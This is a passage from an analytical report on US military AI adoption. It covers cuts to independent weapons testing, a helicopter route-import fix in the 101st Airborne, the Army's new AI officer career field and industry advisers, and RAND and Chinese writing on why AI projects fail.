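Feinberg promised rigorous testing standards for the new programme, but the Pentagon has fewer people to check that it meets them. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, reviews how the services test major systems in realistic conditions and reports to Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. MIT Technology Review put its previous staff at 94.

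Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The services run most of the trials themselves, so testing has not stopped. But when the Army asked to release Patriot's new software after the losses of 2003, it mostly ignored bad results. An outside office is useful when the people responsible for a programme want to move on. AI systems also need more of its attention than a finished missile does, since each retrained model is partly a new product.

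Without independent figures, favourable claims spread easily. CSIS states that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", and Military Times repeated the sentence in its article on the Marines' reporting tool. CSIS cites evidence of speed and staff savings, including the comparison of 20 people with 2,000, but no measurement of the quality of decisions. Officials' later statements to reporters about Minab give good reason to doubt that the claim holds in general.

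Some of the missing testing could be done closer to the users. A programme office can pay a testing firm under a separate contract, as Project Maven did, and units can log rejected alerts. Neither can fully replace testers whose careers do not depend on the programme, because the firm wants its contract renewed and each unit sees only its own cases.

### A helicopter route at the 101st Airborne

A small repair may need many people, as a problem in the 101st Airborne Division shows. Army helicopter crews plan their flights in a program called the Aviation Mission Planning System. During a 2024 exercise, one of the division's aviation battalions found that this program could not pass routes to Maven, so staff had to copy each planned route onto the shared map by hand (Badder, 2025, *TF Cardinal Innovates with Maven*).

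Copying took time and risked mistakes. If a battalion plans 30 routes a day with 15 points each, and staff mistype one point in 500, they will add about one wrong point to the map each day. Most would be harmless, but a displaced route could lead an artillery or air defence unit to expect helicopters in the wrong valley. In 2003, the planners of the Tornado's route home failed to allow for the Patriot batteries. That kind of mistake is easier to catch when everyone can see the same correct routes.

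The battalion spent several months on the problem with the division's operational data team, its knowledge management officers and Palantir's field representatives. The aviators knew what a route had to show, the data team knew the division's systems, and the company's people knew what Maven could accept. They found that an existing airspace system could publish the routes in a daily order that Maven already read. This worked, but the data passed through an extra system and an extra document on the way.

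Lieutenant Colonel Robert Wells, the battalion's commander, thought his soldiers could do better. He gave the job to Sergeant Brandyn Brooks, an aviation operations specialist who started programming at 12. By June 2025, when the unit was in Iraq, Brooks was developing a way to import the mission files directly. Wells's part, which only a commander can do, was to ask for something better than the workaround and give Brooks time to work on it.

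The account comes from the unit's own press release and gives no figures for time saved or errors avoided. Direct import copies a route exactly, even if the crew has since cancelled it, so somebody still has to remove old files. Brooks said that "development isn't done until someone stops me", but he could be posted to another unit at any time. Someone else would then have to maintain the import, as with Transcom's tools when their authors leave.

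### A career for military AI specialists

The Army announced in December 2025 that officers could specialise in AI and machine learning, in a field called 49B. It planned to choose the first volunteers from January 2026 and to transfer them by the end of fiscal year 2026. They receive graduate-level training and then build, deploy and maintain AI systems. The Army has placed them alongside its operations research analysts, who already use mathematics to advise commanders.

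A specialism for AI officers solves some problems that a talented volunteer can't. It lets the personnel system track where these officers are, and lets a division request an officer with that specialism. It could also let promotion boards compare AI officers with each other. Boards have traditionally valued commanding units highly, so an officer who spends years keeping one system accurate risks falling behind one who led a company of tanks. If the boards keep their old preferences, ambitious officers will leave the technical work as soon as they can.

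Rank is another limit. The Army opened the field to officers first and said it was considering warrant officers, who are technical experts and tend to stay longer in one kind of work. Brooks, a sergeant, could not join. The Army will presumably keep finding some of its best programmers in jobs such as flight operations, and it needs a way to give them time and credit without first making them officers.

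Teams lose knowledge when people move regularly, even where the career path works well. A six-person data team on three-year postings loses two people a year on average. Newcomers can learn the software from a course, but they need months with a staff to learn which reports it trusts and why it chose a threshold. Moves also help, because an officer who has seen a model fail in Europe may recognise the same failure in the Pacific. Staggered postings with a few weeks of overlap would keep more of the knowledge than replacing a whole team at once.

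Military pay depends mainly on rank and years of service, so companies can easily offer a good developer more. The Army can offer interesting problems, paid study and a sense of purpose, and some people will stay for those. A force that trains specialists should still expect many to leave after their required service. Some will join its suppliers, where engineers who understand a headquarters may be useful. Those who remain may start to see a supplier as their next employer.

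In June 2025 the Army Reserve tried to bring in knowledge from industry by commissioning four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. According to press reports, they serve about 120 hours a year, or 15 working days. That is enough time to advise generals on hiring and technology, but far too little to learn how a particular staff uses a system.

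Sankar's position shows the conflict of interest most clearly, because he was chief technology officer of the company that supplies Maven. The Army said that the four would not work on projects that could benefit their employers. Such a rule can keep an adviser out of a contract decision, but it is harder to apply to broad advice. A general who hears that the Army needs one integrated data platform may infer which supplier to choose, even if the adviser never names one. Publishing the subjects the four advise on would let others judge whether the rule works.

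Most officers will never be specialists, so they need different training. In March 2026 the Army told its Command and General Staff College, which educates majors, to put Maven in the core curriculum. This could reach many of the people who will run future headquarters staffs. The training will help most if students also practise with wrong outputs and old records, since those who learn only how to operate the system will be in the same position as the Patriot crews.

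The GAO reported in December 2023 that the Pentagon had not fully defined and identified its AI workforce, so it could not reliably assess how large that workforce was or which skills it lacked. Officials had described some AI jobs but had not set a timetable for finishing the task or made anyone responsible for it. The Army can at least count the officers in its new field, but that count leaves out people such as Brooks. A headquarters could also have several AI officers and nobody who maintains its data.

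### Failed projects and a Chinese comparison

Research on civilian projects suggests that technical specialists alone will not be enough. For the RAND study *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed*, Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry (2024) interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers, 50 from industry and 15 from universities. The interviewees most often said projects failed because leaders misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem. Developers then built models that performed well on the wrong measure or did not fit the way people worked. Other causes were poor data, a preference for using new technology over solving users' problems, weak infrastructure and tasks too hard for AI.

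RAND's researchers advise leaders to choose problems that will last and commit a team to each for at least a year. That advice suits maintaining a targeting model better than the work at Transcom, where some problems lasted a week and a tool built in a day was useful. The interviews are biased because the researchers spoke to engineers but not to the managers whom the engineers blamed. A manager might have said that the developers never asked. Whoever was at fault, the two groups had not agreed on what the model was for, and a larger budget or faster security approval would not have fixed that.

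Chinese military writers also complain that the People's Liberation Army has too few officers who understand both command and technology, and call for education that combines the two. The army has long had separate career tracks for command and technical officers, which probably makes the shortage worse. Dennis Blasko, a former American army attaché, showed in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019) that the army's newspapers also criticise commanders for the "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation or make an operational decision.

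If that criticism is fair, better software would not solve the problem, because these commanders would still be weak in the judgement that prediction makes more valuable. But official newspapers criticise officers partly to make them improve, so the articles are better evidence that Chinese leaders are worried about the gap than of how large it is.
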